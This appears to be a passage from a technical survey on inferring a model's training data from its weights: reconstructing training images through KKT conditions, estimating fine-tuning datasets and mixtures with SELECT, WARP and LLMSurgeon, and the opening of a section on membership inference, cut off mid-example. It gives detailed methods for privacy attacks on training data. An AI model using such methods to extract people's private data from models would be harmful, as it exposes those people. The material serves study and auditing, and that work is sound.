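Most of the methods described so far recover general facts about a model's training, such as its subject or its reward. For some small image classifiers, researchers have also recovered recognisable copies of individual training images from the weights. Although each training step uses only the average gradient over a batch, the weights of such a classifier approach a form that depends on particular examples if training goes on long enough. An investigator can then search for images that would produce that form.

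### Why a classifier's weights can contain its data

Suppose a network $\Phi(\theta; x)$ gives a positive number for pictures of animals and a negative number for vehicles. If the label $y$ is +1 for animals and −1 for vehicles, then $y\Phi$ is positive whenever the network is right. The usual loss for this task is the logistic loss:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i \Phi(\theta; x_i)}\right)$$

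Once the network classifies every example correctly, larger weights always give a lower loss, so the weights keep growing. Each example's influence on the next training step shrinks roughly in proportion to $e^{-y\Phi}$. An example with $y\Phi = 10$ has about 22,000 times the influence of one with $y\Phi = 20$. Eventually almost all the influence comes from the margin examples, which are the ones nearest the boundary between the two classes.

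Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, start from a theorem that makes this precise, which Lyu and Li and then Ji and Telgarsky had proved. It concerns the problem of finding the smallest weights that still give every example a clear margin:

$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i \Phi(\theta; x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i$$

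Nobody asks the training program to solve this problem. The theorem shows that gradient descent nevertheless moves the weights, apart from their overall scale, towards a point that meets the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for it. These are the standard requirements for a solution to a problem with inequality constraints:

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stationarity | $\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i y_i \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i)$ | The weights are a weighted sum of the network's gradients at the training examples |
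| Primal feasibility | $y_i \Phi(\theta; x_i) \ge 1$ | Every example is on the correct side, at least as far out as the margin |
| Dual feasibility | $\lambda_i \ge 0$ | No example has a negative multiplier |
| Complementary slackness | $\lambda_i = 0$ unless $y_i \Phi(\theta; x_i) = 1$ | Only margin examples contribute to the sum |

The stationarity condition is the useful one for an investigator because its only unknowns are the examples $x_i$, their labels and the multipliers $\lambda_i$. The weight file gives $\theta$, and anyone who can run the network can calculate its gradient for any input.

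The theorem has strict assumptions. The network must be homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its weights by some factor multiplies its output by a fixed power of that factor. This rules out most biases, as well as skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. The network must also classify all its training examples correctly at some point, and training must then continue forever in infinitely small steps.

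### Searching for the images

Haim and colleagues turn the stationarity condition into a search. They begin with $m$ candidate images made of random noise, label half of them +1 and half −1, and give each a random multiplier. They then adjust the candidates and multipliers, leaving the network's weights alone, to reduce the mismatch

$$\left\| \theta - \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i y_i \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i) \right\|^2$$

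Two penalties discourage negative multipliers and pixel values outside the normal range. The investigator doesn't need to know the exact number of training images, $n$, as long as $m$ is at least $2n$. Surplus candidates can duplicate others or end up with a multiplier of zero.

The main tests used fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. One learned to tell animals from vehicles using 500 small colour photos from CIFAR-10, and another learned to tell odd from even digits using 500 handwritten digits from MNIST. Each weight supplies one equation, so the CIFAR-10 network gives about 4.1 million equations, while its training images contain about 1.5 million pixel values. Haim and colleagues give this surplus of equations as a reason to expect the search could work, though it doesn't guarantee a single solution.

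Haim and colleagues recovered dozens of images from these networks, slightly noisy but easy to match with the originals. Simpler methods did much worse. At most three or four of the 1,000 units in the first layer had weights that looked like a training image, and searching for inputs that maximise the network's output produced only blurry composites. As the theorem predicts, the good reconstructions were of margin examples.

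The networks were also useful classifiers, with accuracies of 77.6% on new photos and 88.0% on new digits. However, their training was unusual because it ran for a million passes through the data, used every example at each step, and started with extremely small weights in the first layer. Reconstructions were worse when training was shorter or started from a standard initialization.

Haim and colleagues also needed the original images to tell which reconstructions had succeeded. For a network trained on 500 images, they ran the search 100 times with different settings and got 100,000 candidates, many of them noise. They then looked for the candidate most similar to each training image. This is a fair way to show that the weights contain the images, but an investigator without the training set couldn't do it.

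### More classes, other losses and larger images

In *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023) extended the method to several classes by replacing $y\Phi$ with the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score of any other class. They counted a reconstruction as good if its structural similarity to a training image was at least 0.4, where identical images score 1. With the number of training images held at 500, increasing the number of classes from two to ten raised the number of good reconstructions from 40 to 101. They attribute the increase to there being more boundaries between classes, and so more examples close to a boundary.

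They also found a way to avoid the theorem's infinite training time. Many developers use weight decay, which in its simplest form adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\sum_i \ell(\Phi(\theta; x_i), y_i) + \frac{c}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

When training reaches a minimum, the gradient of this total is zero. Rearranging gives

$$\theta = -\frac{1}{c} \sum_i \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \Phi}(x_i) \, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i)$$

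The weights are again a weighted sum of gradients at the training examples, but now for almost any loss function $\ell$. Buzaglo and colleagues recovered images from networks trained to predict numbers instead of classes. In these networks, the examples with the highest loss were the easiest to recover. Weight decay also made the method work with standard starting weights and with a small convolutional network, a type Haim and colleagues had struggled with.

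| Network | Training images | Good reconstructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two classes, layers of more than 10 units | 10 | all 10 |
| Two classes, layers of 1,000 units | 500 | 40 (8%) |
| Ten classes, layers of 1,000 units | 500 | 101 (20%) |
| Layers of 10,000 units | 5,000 | some, at lower quality |

*Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (Oz, Yehudai and colleagues, 2024) tested a more realistic case. In transfer learning, a developer uses a large public model to turn each image into an embedding (in this study, a list of 768 numbers) and trains only a small classifier on these embeddings. Oz and colleagues trained such classifiers on 100 photos of food or wildlife. In the two-class tests, all but one of the classifiers were more than 95% accurate on new photos.

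They recovered the embeddings with the same kind of search and then, for each one, looked for an image that the public model would turn into that embedding. Many of the results clearly resembled training photos, although quality depended on the public model. With OpenAI's CLIP, they had to use an image generator to produce the images, which often matched the training photos only in the kind of subject.

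Converting one embedding back into an image took about half an hour on a graphics processor. Each classifier gave at least 25,000 candidates, so converting them all would have taken more than 12,000 hours. In their first tests, Oz and colleagues chose which candidates to convert by comparing them with the real embeddings of the training images. They then developed a method that doesn't need the training set. It groups similar candidates and converts one representative of each group. This probably works because separate searches are more likely to arrive at the same real example than at the same noise.

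### Different data, same weights

A linear classifier with two inputs and no bias shows why a successful search can still give the wrong answer. Its output is $w \cdot x$, and its gradient with respect to $w$ is simply $x$, so stationarity becomes

$$w = \sum_i \lambda_i y_i x_i$$

Suppose the developer trained it on the point (1, 0), labelled +, and the point (−1, 0), labelled −. The smallest weights that give both points a margin of 1 are $w = (1, 0)$, and multipliers of one half satisfy the equation:

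$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1, 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}(-1, 0) = (1, 0)$$

Now suppose the points were (1, 5) and (−1, 5) instead:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1, 5) - \tfrac{1}{2}(-1, 5) = (1, 0)$$

These also lie exactly on the margin and meet all four conditions. So do (1, $t$) and (−1, $t$) for any value of $t$. Every pair gives the same weights, so no analysis of the weights can reveal which pair the developer used.

Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, prove that networks with the common ReLU activation function, $\max(0, z)$, have the same weakness. Each hidden unit of a ReLU network is either on or off for a given input. Among inputs that switch on the same units, a two-layer network behaves like a linear one, so an investigator can rearrange examples without disturbing the stationarity equation. Two examples with the same label and the same active units can merge into a weighted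 average. One example $x$ can also split into two, $x + \alpha v$ and $x - \beta v$, because

$$\lambda x = \frac{\lambda \beta}{\alpha + \beta}(x + \alpha v) + \frac{\lambda \alpha}{\alpha + \beta}(x - \beta v)$$

The split is valid as long as both new points activate the same units as $x$ and stay in the same class. How far apart they can be depends on the data. Refael and colleagues prove that if the training examples of a two-layer network don't span the whole input space, there are false training sets arbitrarily far from the real one. At a KKT point, each hidden unit's incoming weights are a weighted sum of training examples, so moving a point perpendicular to all the examples doesn't affect any unit. Every point in these false sets can also lie on the margin, so knowing the margin wouldn't distinguish them from the real set.

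This condition is easy to meet. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so 500 images can't span the input space. Even if the examples only nearly fit in a smaller space, false points can still move some distance, and they can move further as the network gets closer to a KKT point.

From this, Refael and colleagues conclude that longer training makes a network less vulnerable to reconstruction. In experiments by Haim and colleagues, however, longer training led to better reconstructions. The two results are compatible because the experiments in which reconstructions improved restricted the pixel values, while the proof assumes that the investigator knows nothing about what the data look like.

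### Conditions that make recovery possible

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction*, asked which networks determine their margin examples. They studied two-layer networks with activation function $z^\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$ the network is linear, and the KKT conditions determine only the total $\sum_i \lambda_i y_i x_i$, as in the example with two points. With $\alpha = 2$, the conditions determine only the matrix $\sum_i \lambda_i y_i x_i x_i^\top$. Reversing the sign of every number in an example leaves this matrix unchanged, and many other sets of examples give the same matrix.

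For powers of three or more, Shen and colleagues prove that the weights almost always determine every margin example exactly. Their assumptions are that the weights satisfy the KKT conditions, that the examples are linearly independent and have length 1, and that the hidden units are numerous and varied enough. With $d$ inputs, the network needs at least

$$N = \binom{d + \alpha - 2}{\alpha - 1}$$

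hidden units. For CIFAR-10 images and $\alpha = 3$, that comes to about 4.7 million. The units also can't be varied enough unless the margin examples span the whole input space, since each unit's incoming weights are a weighted sum of those examples. This would take 3,072 independent images, all on the margin. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict Refael and colleagues, whose most distant false sets exist when the examples don't span the space. But it also doesn't explain why the search works on ReLU networks with 1,000 units per layer and 500 images.

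The same work improves the search with a technique called sample splitting. When progress stalls, the program checks whether replacing a candidate with two slightly different copies, each with half the multiplier, would reduce the mismatch. In tests on networks trained on 100 images, 21 of the 25 reconstructions shown for each of CIFAR-10 and MNIST got closer to the originals. CIFAR-10 candidates that were poor matches before splitting changed little. Splitting helps the search escape bad solutions, but it can't show which of several solutions that fit perfectly is the real training set.

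Other researchers get stronger results by assuming that the investigator also has the starting weights. In *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025) analyse networks with a fixed random first layer and a trained second layer. They find that recovering all the data requires the number of trained weights, $p$, to be well above $dn$, the number of values in the training set. For 100 CIFAR-10 images, $dn$ is 307,200. With ten times that many weights, the recovered images looked the same as the originals.

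The random first layer helps because it responds to every direction in the input, including those absent from the data. Iurada and colleagues also assume that every example has the same known length, which would rule out most of the false pairs in the two-point example. Even so, some of their ReLU networks returned photographic negatives of the training images.

Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* that approximate recovery is very likely for networks of this type at a large enough finite width. The proof requires a smooth, bounded activation function, examples that are some distance apart, and a search that finds the best possible solution, which gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find. For networks in which every layer is trained, they use the singular vectors of the first layer's weight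 change to find the directions that the data occupy, and search only in those directions. On synthetic data, this worked with about half the network width that a full search needed.

Developers rarely keep or publish a network's random starting weights, so these methods don't suit a model trained from scratch. They are better suited to a fine-tune of a public model, where the base model supplies the starting weights. The tests on fully trained networks used 10 to 100 images.

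### What knowledge of natural images adds

In the two-point example, knowing that every coordinate lies between −1 and 1 would rule out (1, 5) and (−1, 5), but not (1, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5). In a real search, knowing the pixel range similarly rules out some candidates but still leaves more than one.

Refael and colleagues tested how much this knowledge matters. They trained a network on 500 random points at distance 1 from the origin, then started the search at various distances. The final mismatch was always between 330 and 332, but searches that started at the wrong distance ended at points much further from the real ones. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 images after adding a constant to every pixel, and ran the search without correcting for it. Adding 0.5 left only vague traces of the originals, and adding 5 left nothing recognisable. Many of the reconstructions looked like several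 training images averaged together, as expected from the merging argument.

Refael and colleagues suggest that developers could protect their data by adding a secret constant of this kind. This would offer little protection against someone with the complete working code, because the code has to add the same constant to every new image before classifying it.

More detailed knowledge of images can help where the pixel range isn't enough. In *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks*, Elbaz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) studied networks designed to give the same output for an image and its mirror image. Both versions fit the equation equally well, and the search tended to find a blend of the two. Elbaz and colleagues then generated the candidates with an untrained convolutional network, which favours smooth shapes over noise. For a network trained on 50 images of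 digits, this reduced the average dissimilarity between the reconstructions and the training images from 0.464 to 0.285, where 0 is a perfect match.

An image generator can also supply detail that the weights don't contain. The generator that Oz and colleagues used for CLIP could turn a poor embedding into a convincing photo of the right kind of food. A realistic reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the developer trained on that exact photo. The evidence would be stronger if independent searches, with different starting points and different assumptions about images, arrived at the same distinctive details.

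### Why the method hasn't carried over to large language models

The search makes many small adjustments to its candidates, such as making a pixel slightly brighter. Tokens can't be adjusted this way because there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". An investigator could instead adjust the tokens' embeddings and then pick the nearest real token at each position. But if the search ends at an average of several examples, as it often does with images, the nearest tokens may not form any sentence in the training data.

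The amount of data is a harder limit. Iurada and colleagues suspect that recovering a whole dataset is impossible when the weights can store far less than the data require. For example, gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they would provide less than one bit per token for two trillion training tokens, which is too little to record ordinary text. A model can still memorise particular passages.

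Fine-tuning datasets can be small enough to avoid this limit, but training usually stops too early for reconstruction to work. Haim and colleagues went through their data a million times, until the loss was almost zero, while developers of language models typically go through a fine-tuning dataset only a few times. The loss also normally stays well above zero, because a model can't predict every next token with near certainty unless it has memorised the text. The version based on weight decay doesn't need zero loss, but training must have settled at a minimum.

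Transformers also have skip connections, which break the assumption of homogeneity, and developers usually train them with Adam or Muon instead of plain gradient descent. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) gives KKT conditions for other measures of weight size. In these conditions, a different function of the weights replaces $\theta$ in the stationarity equation, so an investigator who used the original equation could be solving the wrong problem.

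Work on transformers up to 2026 has dealt with easier cases. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Iurada and colleagues report recovering training images from a vision transformer, which shows that the architecture alone doesn't rule out reconstruction. But the model's inputs were images, and the method again used the starting weights of the last layer.

*FedSpy-LLM* (2026) reconstructs text from language models' gradients, which participants share when they train a model together without sharing their data. Because a layer's gradient is built from its inputs, the gradient for a small batch can reveal a lot about the batch's text. But a weight change usually combines many such gradients, so an investigator could recover a single one only in unusual cases, such as a fine-tune that consisted of one plain gradient step.

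The problem is much easier when the investigator has candidate texts and doesn't have to invent the inputs. *ImpMIA* (2025) uses the stationarity equation to test whether given examples were in the training data. Researchers who study fine-tuned language models can select similar text from a large collection instead of reconstructing the original.

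## Estimating the content and mixture of a fine-tuning dataset

An investigator who can't reconstruct a fine-tuning dataset may still be able to find public texts that would have changed the weights in a similar way. They may also be able to estimate the dataset's mixture, meaning the share that came from each kind of text. The main weight-based methods for both tasks rely on the same idea.

### A text's push on the weights

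Training on a text moves the weights along the negative of that text's gradient, which can be thought of as the text's push. If a developer fine-tuned a model with a single plain gradient step on the whole dataset, the weight change would be the average push of the $n$ examples times the learning rate:

$$\Delta W = -\eta \, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla \ell(x_i; \theta_0)$$

A text whose push points the same way as $\Delta W$ is therefore more likely to resemble the data.

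Suppose a model has only two weights, and fine-tuning changed them by (2, 1). The investigator calculates the pushes of four candidate texts and their inner products with the weight change:

| Candidate | Push | Inner product with (2, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Football report | (2, 0) | 4 |
| Another football report | (2.1, 0) | 4.2 |
| Story about share prices | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Recipe | (−1, 2) | 0 |

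The recipe's push is perpendicular to the weight change, so nothing suggests that the data contained recipes. The two football reports score highest, but their combined push is (4.1, 0), which doesn't change the second weight. One football report plus the story about share prices gives (2, 1), which is in exactly the same direction as the weight change. Choosing texts as a set is therefore better than ranking them one by one.

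Fine-tuning takes many steps, and every gradient changes as the weights move. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (Zhou, Solombrino et al., 2025) proves that the formula above is exact after one full-dataset step and approximately right after several if the learning rate is small. In the paper's tests on image models, the gradients from the first five passes through the data all had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the gradient from the first pass. The proof doesn't cover Adam, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight.

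### How SELECT chooses texts

Morris and colleagues turned this idea into a method called SELECT, which picks a small subset of a large public text collection. It needs the base model and assumes the investigator knows the optimiser and the number of training steps.

If the unknown model is a classifier, each candidate text needs a label before its gradient can be calculated. SELECT uses the fine-tuned model's prediction for the text as the label. Most candidates are unrelated to the classifier's task, and the later steps are supposed to discard them.

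The investigator also lacks the checkpoints that the developer passed through during fine-tuning. SELECT replaces them with points on the straight line between the two models:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\alpha} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_f$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, every weight is halfway between its base value and its final value. SELECT calculates each candidate's gradient at several of these points and averages how well it matches the direction toward the final model. Training probably followed a curved path, so the interpolated checkpoints only approximate the real ones.

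To reduce computation, SELECT uses only the last layer's gradient, which still has about 51 million numbers per text in GPT-2 medium, the model used in the main tests. SELECT then multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to shrink it to 4,096 numbers. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that this approximately preserves inner products, the only quantities the method uses. SELECT still did better than random selection with just 512 numbers per text.

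Finally, SELECT builds its dataset greedily, at each step adding the text that most improves the match between the running total and the weight change. The formula in the paper doesn't quite match this procedure, because it scores a set by adding up its members' separate inner products. The best set is then always the top individual scorers, such as the two football reports. Greedy selection gives a different answer only if the program compares directions, for example by dividing by the length of the total, so the code presumably does something like this.

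### Useful substitutes for the original data

Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium on 10,000 examples from each of three classification datasets. They then used SELECT to choose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and trained a fresh copy of the base model on those 1,000. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting classifiers.

| Task | Random passages | Top gradient scores | SELECT | Real data |
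| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AG News (4 news topics) | 65.6% | 48.0% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia (14 categories) | 40.2% | 20.5% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB (good or bad film review) | 55.2% | 53.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

SELECT beat random selection on all three tasks, but its result on IMDB was still poor, since guessing would score 50%. Passages with the highest individual scores did worse than random ones, which Morris and colleagues attribute to the high-scoring passages being too similar to one another. The real data had an advantage because it contained ten times as many examples.

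They also fine-tuned two Llama models on general documents and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. For the model with 3 billion weights, training on random texts gave a perplexity of 3.31, texts chosen by SELECT gave 2.30, and the real data gave 2.01. For the model with 1 billion weights, the figures were 4.15, 2.61 and 2.15. But on the smaller model, choosing the candidates with the lowest perplexity gave 2.63, which is almost as good as SELECT and requires no gradients.

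These results show that SELECT finds useful training data, but not that it finds the data the developer used. Morris and colleagues measured the similarity of two datasets by embedding each text and calculating how far one set of embeddings would have to move to match the other. On AG News, this distance was 1.11 for random passages and 1.07 for SELECT's choices. It fell to 0.685 when they replaced SELECT's choices with real examples, so SELECT had covered less than a tenth of the gap between random passages and real data. For the Llama models, the distance barely changed, from 1.331 to 1.329. Similarity also didn't track usefulness very well. The lowest-perplexity passages were slightly closer to AG News than SELECT's, at 1.06, but training on them gave an accuracy of only 63%.

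In the main tests, SELECT couldn't find the original texts because the pool contained only Wikipedia passages. Morris and colleagues also tried other pools. When SELECT could choose from AG News itself, accuracy on AG News was 81.8%, barely higher than the 79.2% with Wikipedia. An investigator therefore can't tell from a good result whether the pool contained the developer's source. The pool does have to be reasonably relevant, since accuracy fell to 36.3% when it contained only film reviews.

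Morris and colleagues also mixed the real training examples into the pool, in proportions from about 10% to 90%. As the proportion rose, SELECT's choices became more useful and more similar to the real data. However, a random selection would also have contained more real examples, so the trend alone doesn't show that SELECT can pick them out.

Knowing the original optimiser mattered less than one might expect. With Llama, Morris and colleagues tried every combination of three optimisers for the original fine-tuning and for retraining on the selected texts. SELECT gave a perplexity between 1.97 and 2.73, compared with about 3.4 to 3.8 for random selection.

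### When the right dataset is on the list

An investigator who suspects a few particular datasets can fine-tune reference models on each of them instead of searching a large pool. Rane had trouble inferring the subject of an unfamiliar dataset from simple summaries of the weights, but found it much easier to recognise a familiar one. Rane made three adapters from each of 18 public datasets, using a newly drawn sample for the third. A classifier matched all 54 adapters to the right dataset, compared with the 5.6% expected from guessing. For 15 of the datasets, the new sample overlapped little with the original, so the classifier was probably relying on each dataset's general character rather than on particular examples.

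The reference adapters also have to be trained with the same recipe as the adapter being tested. Rane trained ten more adapters with a LoRA rank of 8 or 64 instead of 16. Even when the reference set included rank-16 adapters trained on the same datasets, the subject predicted from the weight summaries was right for only four of the ten.

### How WARP estimates proportions

WARP, a method Huang and colleagues published in July 2026, estimates how much of a fine-tuning dataset came from each of several known sources, or domains. It uses the base model and a labelled sample, which in the tests had 2,500 texts divided equally among the domains.

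Like SELECT, WARP interpolates between the base model and the fine-tuned one. It creates 15 of these pseudo-checkpoints and, at each one, measures how well every sample text's push lines up with the direction of the fine-tuned model:

$$m_{i,t} = \frac{\langle -g_i(\tilde{\theta}_t), \, v_t \rangle}{\|v_t\|}$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for text $i$ at pseudo-checkpoint $\tilde{\theta}_t$, and $v_t$ is the difference between the fine-tuned weights and that checkpoint. This score comes from *Evaluating Sample Utility for Efficient Data Selection by Mimicking Model Weights* (2025), which used it to filter out unhelpful training examples. If the pseudo-checkpoints lie on a straight line, $v_t$ always points the same way, and only the gradients differ from one checkpoint to the next.

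WARP rescales the scores at each checkpoint to run from 0 to 1 and averages them within each domain, producing a grid with one row per domain and one column per checkpoint. Huang and colleagues offer two ways to convert this grid into proportions.

The simpler one involves no training. It averages each row to get a score $\dot{m}_k$ for domain $k$, then applies a softmax:

$$\hat{\pi}_k = \frac{e^{\dot{m}_k / \tau}}{\sum_j e^{\dot{m}_j / \tau}}$$

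The temperature $\tau$ strongly affects the estimated mixture. If three domains score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, their estimated shares are 37%, 33% and 30% when $\tau$ is 1, but 67%, 24% and 9% when $\tau$ is 0.1. Without models whose mixtures are known, an investigator has little basis for choosing $\tau$.

The other way is to train a small neural network to predict the mixture from the whole grid. This requires reference models, which the investigator makes by fine-tuning the base model on data from the same domains in various known proportions. Huang and colleagues trained the network on 32 reference models at a time and tested it on eight others.

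### Does WARP beat simpler methods?

Huang and colleagues tested WARP on BERT and GPT-2, with 40 mixtures for each of four datasets. The table gives the mean absolute error, averaged over the datasets.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Reference models? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 | no |
| Membership inference | 0.063 | 0.141 | no |
| WARP, untrained | 0.086 | 0.127 | no |
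| WARP, trained | 0.046 | 0.104 | yes |

The membership inference method scores each sample text by how much fine-tuning lowered the model's loss on it. It then labels the texts with the largest drops as training examples and counts them by domain.

Huang and colleagues' claim that the untrained version of WARP "already outperforms all baselines" holds for the GPT-2 average but not for BERT, where membership inference was more accurate on average and on all four datasets. The comparison may overstate membership inference's accuracy, because Huang and colleagues chose the cut-off that made it most accurate at detecting training examples, which an investigator couldn't do without already knowing whether some examples were in the training data. Still, the results in the table give no reason to prefer the untrained version on a model like BERT.

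The trained version had the lowest average error on both models, although membership inference beat it on two of the four datasets for each model. It also took more work, since the investigator has to make dozens of reference models.

The untrained version became less accurate when models were fine-tuned for longer. For GPT-2 models fine-tuned on AG News, its error was 0.175 after 9 passes through the data, 0.183 after 12 and 0.193 after 18. Guessing equal shares would have given an error of 0.179, so the untrained version did worse than this on the two longer runs. The trained version's error stayed between 0.124 and 0.147.

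Replacing the pseudo-checkpoints with real ones saved during fine-tuning usually made the estimates less accurate. With the trained version on BERT, the error rose from 0.046 to 0.074. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because real training paths are noisy, while interpolation gives a smooth path that is easier to interpret. This is convenient for investigators, who won't have the real checkpoints, but it also means that WARP's success is not evidence that interpolation reproduces the real training path.

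### Class labels are an easy substitute for sources

The "domains" in these tests were class labels, such as the four topics in AG News or the five star ratings in Yelp reviews. A classifier's weights can reveal the proportions of its labels quite directly. Suppose the last layer adds a bias $b_j$ to the score of each class $j$. After one gradient step on the whole dataset, the usual loss function for classifiers gives

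$$\Delta b_j = \eta \, (s_j - \bar{p}_j)$$

where $s_j$ is the share of examples with label $j$ and $\bar{p}_j$ is the average probability that the model gave that label before the step. If there are four classes and the model starts by giving each a probability of 0.25, the bias of a class with 70% of the examples rises by $0.45\eta$, and that of a class with 10% falls by $0.15\eta$. Anyone who knows the learning rate can read the shares from four numbers.

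*Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (Chen and Vikalo, 2024) applies a more elaborate version of this calculation to image classifiers that participants train together by sending weight updates. From these updates, the method counts how many examples of each label were used in training. The paper reports near-perfect accuracy on untrained models and high accuracy on trained ones, including after several passes through the data. The method requires knowing the learning rate, batch size and number of passes.

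A language model has no output that stands for "books" or "web pages". The sources of a typical fine-tuning dataset also share most of their vocabulary and may overlap in subject. WARP might therefore do much worse on them than on class labels, but nobody has published a test that measures the difference. Huang and colleagues list larger models, dozens of domains and training in several stages as open problems.

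The investigator must also know which domains to include, because WARP's estimated shares always add up to 100%. If half of a dataset is legal contracts but the investigator lists only news, fiction and code, WARP will divide the full 100% among those three and won't indicate that a domain is missing.

### Larger models and pretraining mixtures

Researchers have estimated data proportions for larger models than BERT and GPT-2, but mainly from the text the models generate rather than from their weights. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (a different team from WARP's) fine-tuned models with about 7 or 8 billion weights on medical conversations in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were female. For Llama 1 trained on both sides of the conversation, estimates of the female share from generated text were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points.

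The method did much worse when the models had learned to produce only the doctor's answers. For Llama 1 models fine-tuned on data with 30% female patients, the estimate was about 67%, close to the base model's 64%. The patient's gender usually appears in the question, so these models had learned little about how common each gender was. Comparing word frequencies with those of reference models reduced the error from 37 percentage points to 11.

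Weight-based methods are harder to apply to pretraining. Even with the random starting weights, an investigator could learn little from the gradients there about the direction of training trillions of tokens later. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, gives two examples of methods for inferring a pretraining mixture. One uses the tokenizer's merge list. The other, from *Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models* (2024), starts from the proportions in text the model generates, and its results are preliminary.

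*Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) tested a simple method of this kind on two models with known mixtures. It prompted each model with single random tokens, generated 2,048 passages and used a classifier to sort them by source. The resulting proportions roughly matched the known mixtures for most sources.

Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, add a correction for the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the classifier assigns 90% of real web text to the web and 10% to books, but mistakes 30% of real book text for web text. If it assigns 72% of a model's output to the web, the true share of web text, $\pi$, must satisfy

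$$0.9\pi + 0.3(1 - \pi) = 0.72$$

which gives 70%. With more domains, LLMSurgeon finds the proportions that come closest to explaining the classifier's output. The correction usually helps only a little. On the first LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, it raised the score from 93.4% to 95.1%.

These scores measure the overlap between the estimated mixture and the true one. Luo and colleagues tested eight models with 1 to 65 billion weights:

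| Domains | Models | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 broad sources | LLaMA, OLMo, Amber | 79–95% |
| 17 sources | Pythia, GPT-Neo | 62–66% |
| 87 programming languages | StarCoder | 30% |

The high scores with six sources are less impressive than they look, because most of the text came from the web. In a further test on OLMo-2, whose data was 95.5% web text, LLMSurgeon scored 89.2%, while answering "all web" without looking at the model would have scored 95.5%. LLMSurgeon did beat that answer on OLMo-3, which Luo and colleagues kept aside until they had fixed all their settings, scoring 86.4% against 76.9%. But it put Wikipedia's share at 8.3% when the true figure was 0.04%, and the share of books at 3.4% when it was 12.6%. Estimates for the smaller sources, which might be the ones that matter in a copyright dispute, can therefore be badly wrong.

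LLMSurgeon did better at estimating how much toxic text was in the training data of small models that Luo and colleagues pretrained themselves. It estimated 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7% when the true shares were 5%, 10% and 20%.

The result also depends on how the investigator defines the domains and prompts the model. The main tests combined two web datasets, C4 and Common Crawl, into one domain. When Luo and colleagues listed them separately, the score for the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model fell from 95.1% to 42.4%, because C4 is a filtered part of Common Crawl and the classifier couldn't tell them apart. The choice of prompts also changed the score, and an investigator who didn't already know the mixture couldn't tell which prompts would give the better estimate. Switching from neutral prompts to ones that called for explanatory writing cut the score on OLMo-1B from 94.5% to 22.7% but raised it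 on Amber from 78.9% to 91.5%.

Luo and colleagues warn that training a model to follow instructions or satisfy human preferences may move its output away from its pretraining mixture, even if the developer isn't trying to disguise the mixture.

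## Testing whether a particular text was in the training data

Membership inference starts with a copy of a particular text, such as a novel or medical record, and tests whether the developer trained the model on it. An estimate of the dataset's mixture can't show this.

Membership inference is a hypothesis test whose null hypothesis is that the training data did not contain the text. The investigator calculates a number from the model and the text, and rejects the null hypothesis if a model trained without the text would be unlikely to produce that number. A good test has a low false-positive rate and a high true-positive rate, which is the share of training texts it correctly identifies. Most versions run the model on the text, so they aren't weights-only methods.

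### From the loss test to LiRA

The simplest test measures the model's loss on the text and classifies it as a training text if the loss is below some threshold. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tried this on an image classifier in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. When half the images were training images, the test classified about 60% of them all correctly. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the test should have been most reliable, only 48% were training images. The test was much better at recognising images outside the training set, and was right about all of the 1% with the highest loss.

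A single loss threshold is unreliable because some texts are easier to predict than others. A standard copyright notice has a low loss whether or not it was in the training data, while a poem full of invented words may have a high loss even if it was. The threshold should therefore depend on the text.

Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, finds out how hard each example is by training reference models. Half of them have the example in their training data and half don't. The investigator measures every reference model's loss on the example and fits one normal distribution to each half. (For classifiers, Carlini and colleagues first transform the loss to make it closer to normal.) If the unknown model's loss is $\ell$, the result is the ratio of the two densities:

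$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\ell \mid \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}})}{p(\ell \mid \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}})}$$

Suppose the loss on a poem averages 2.0 for reference models trained on it and 2.6 for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the unknown model's loss is 2.1, then

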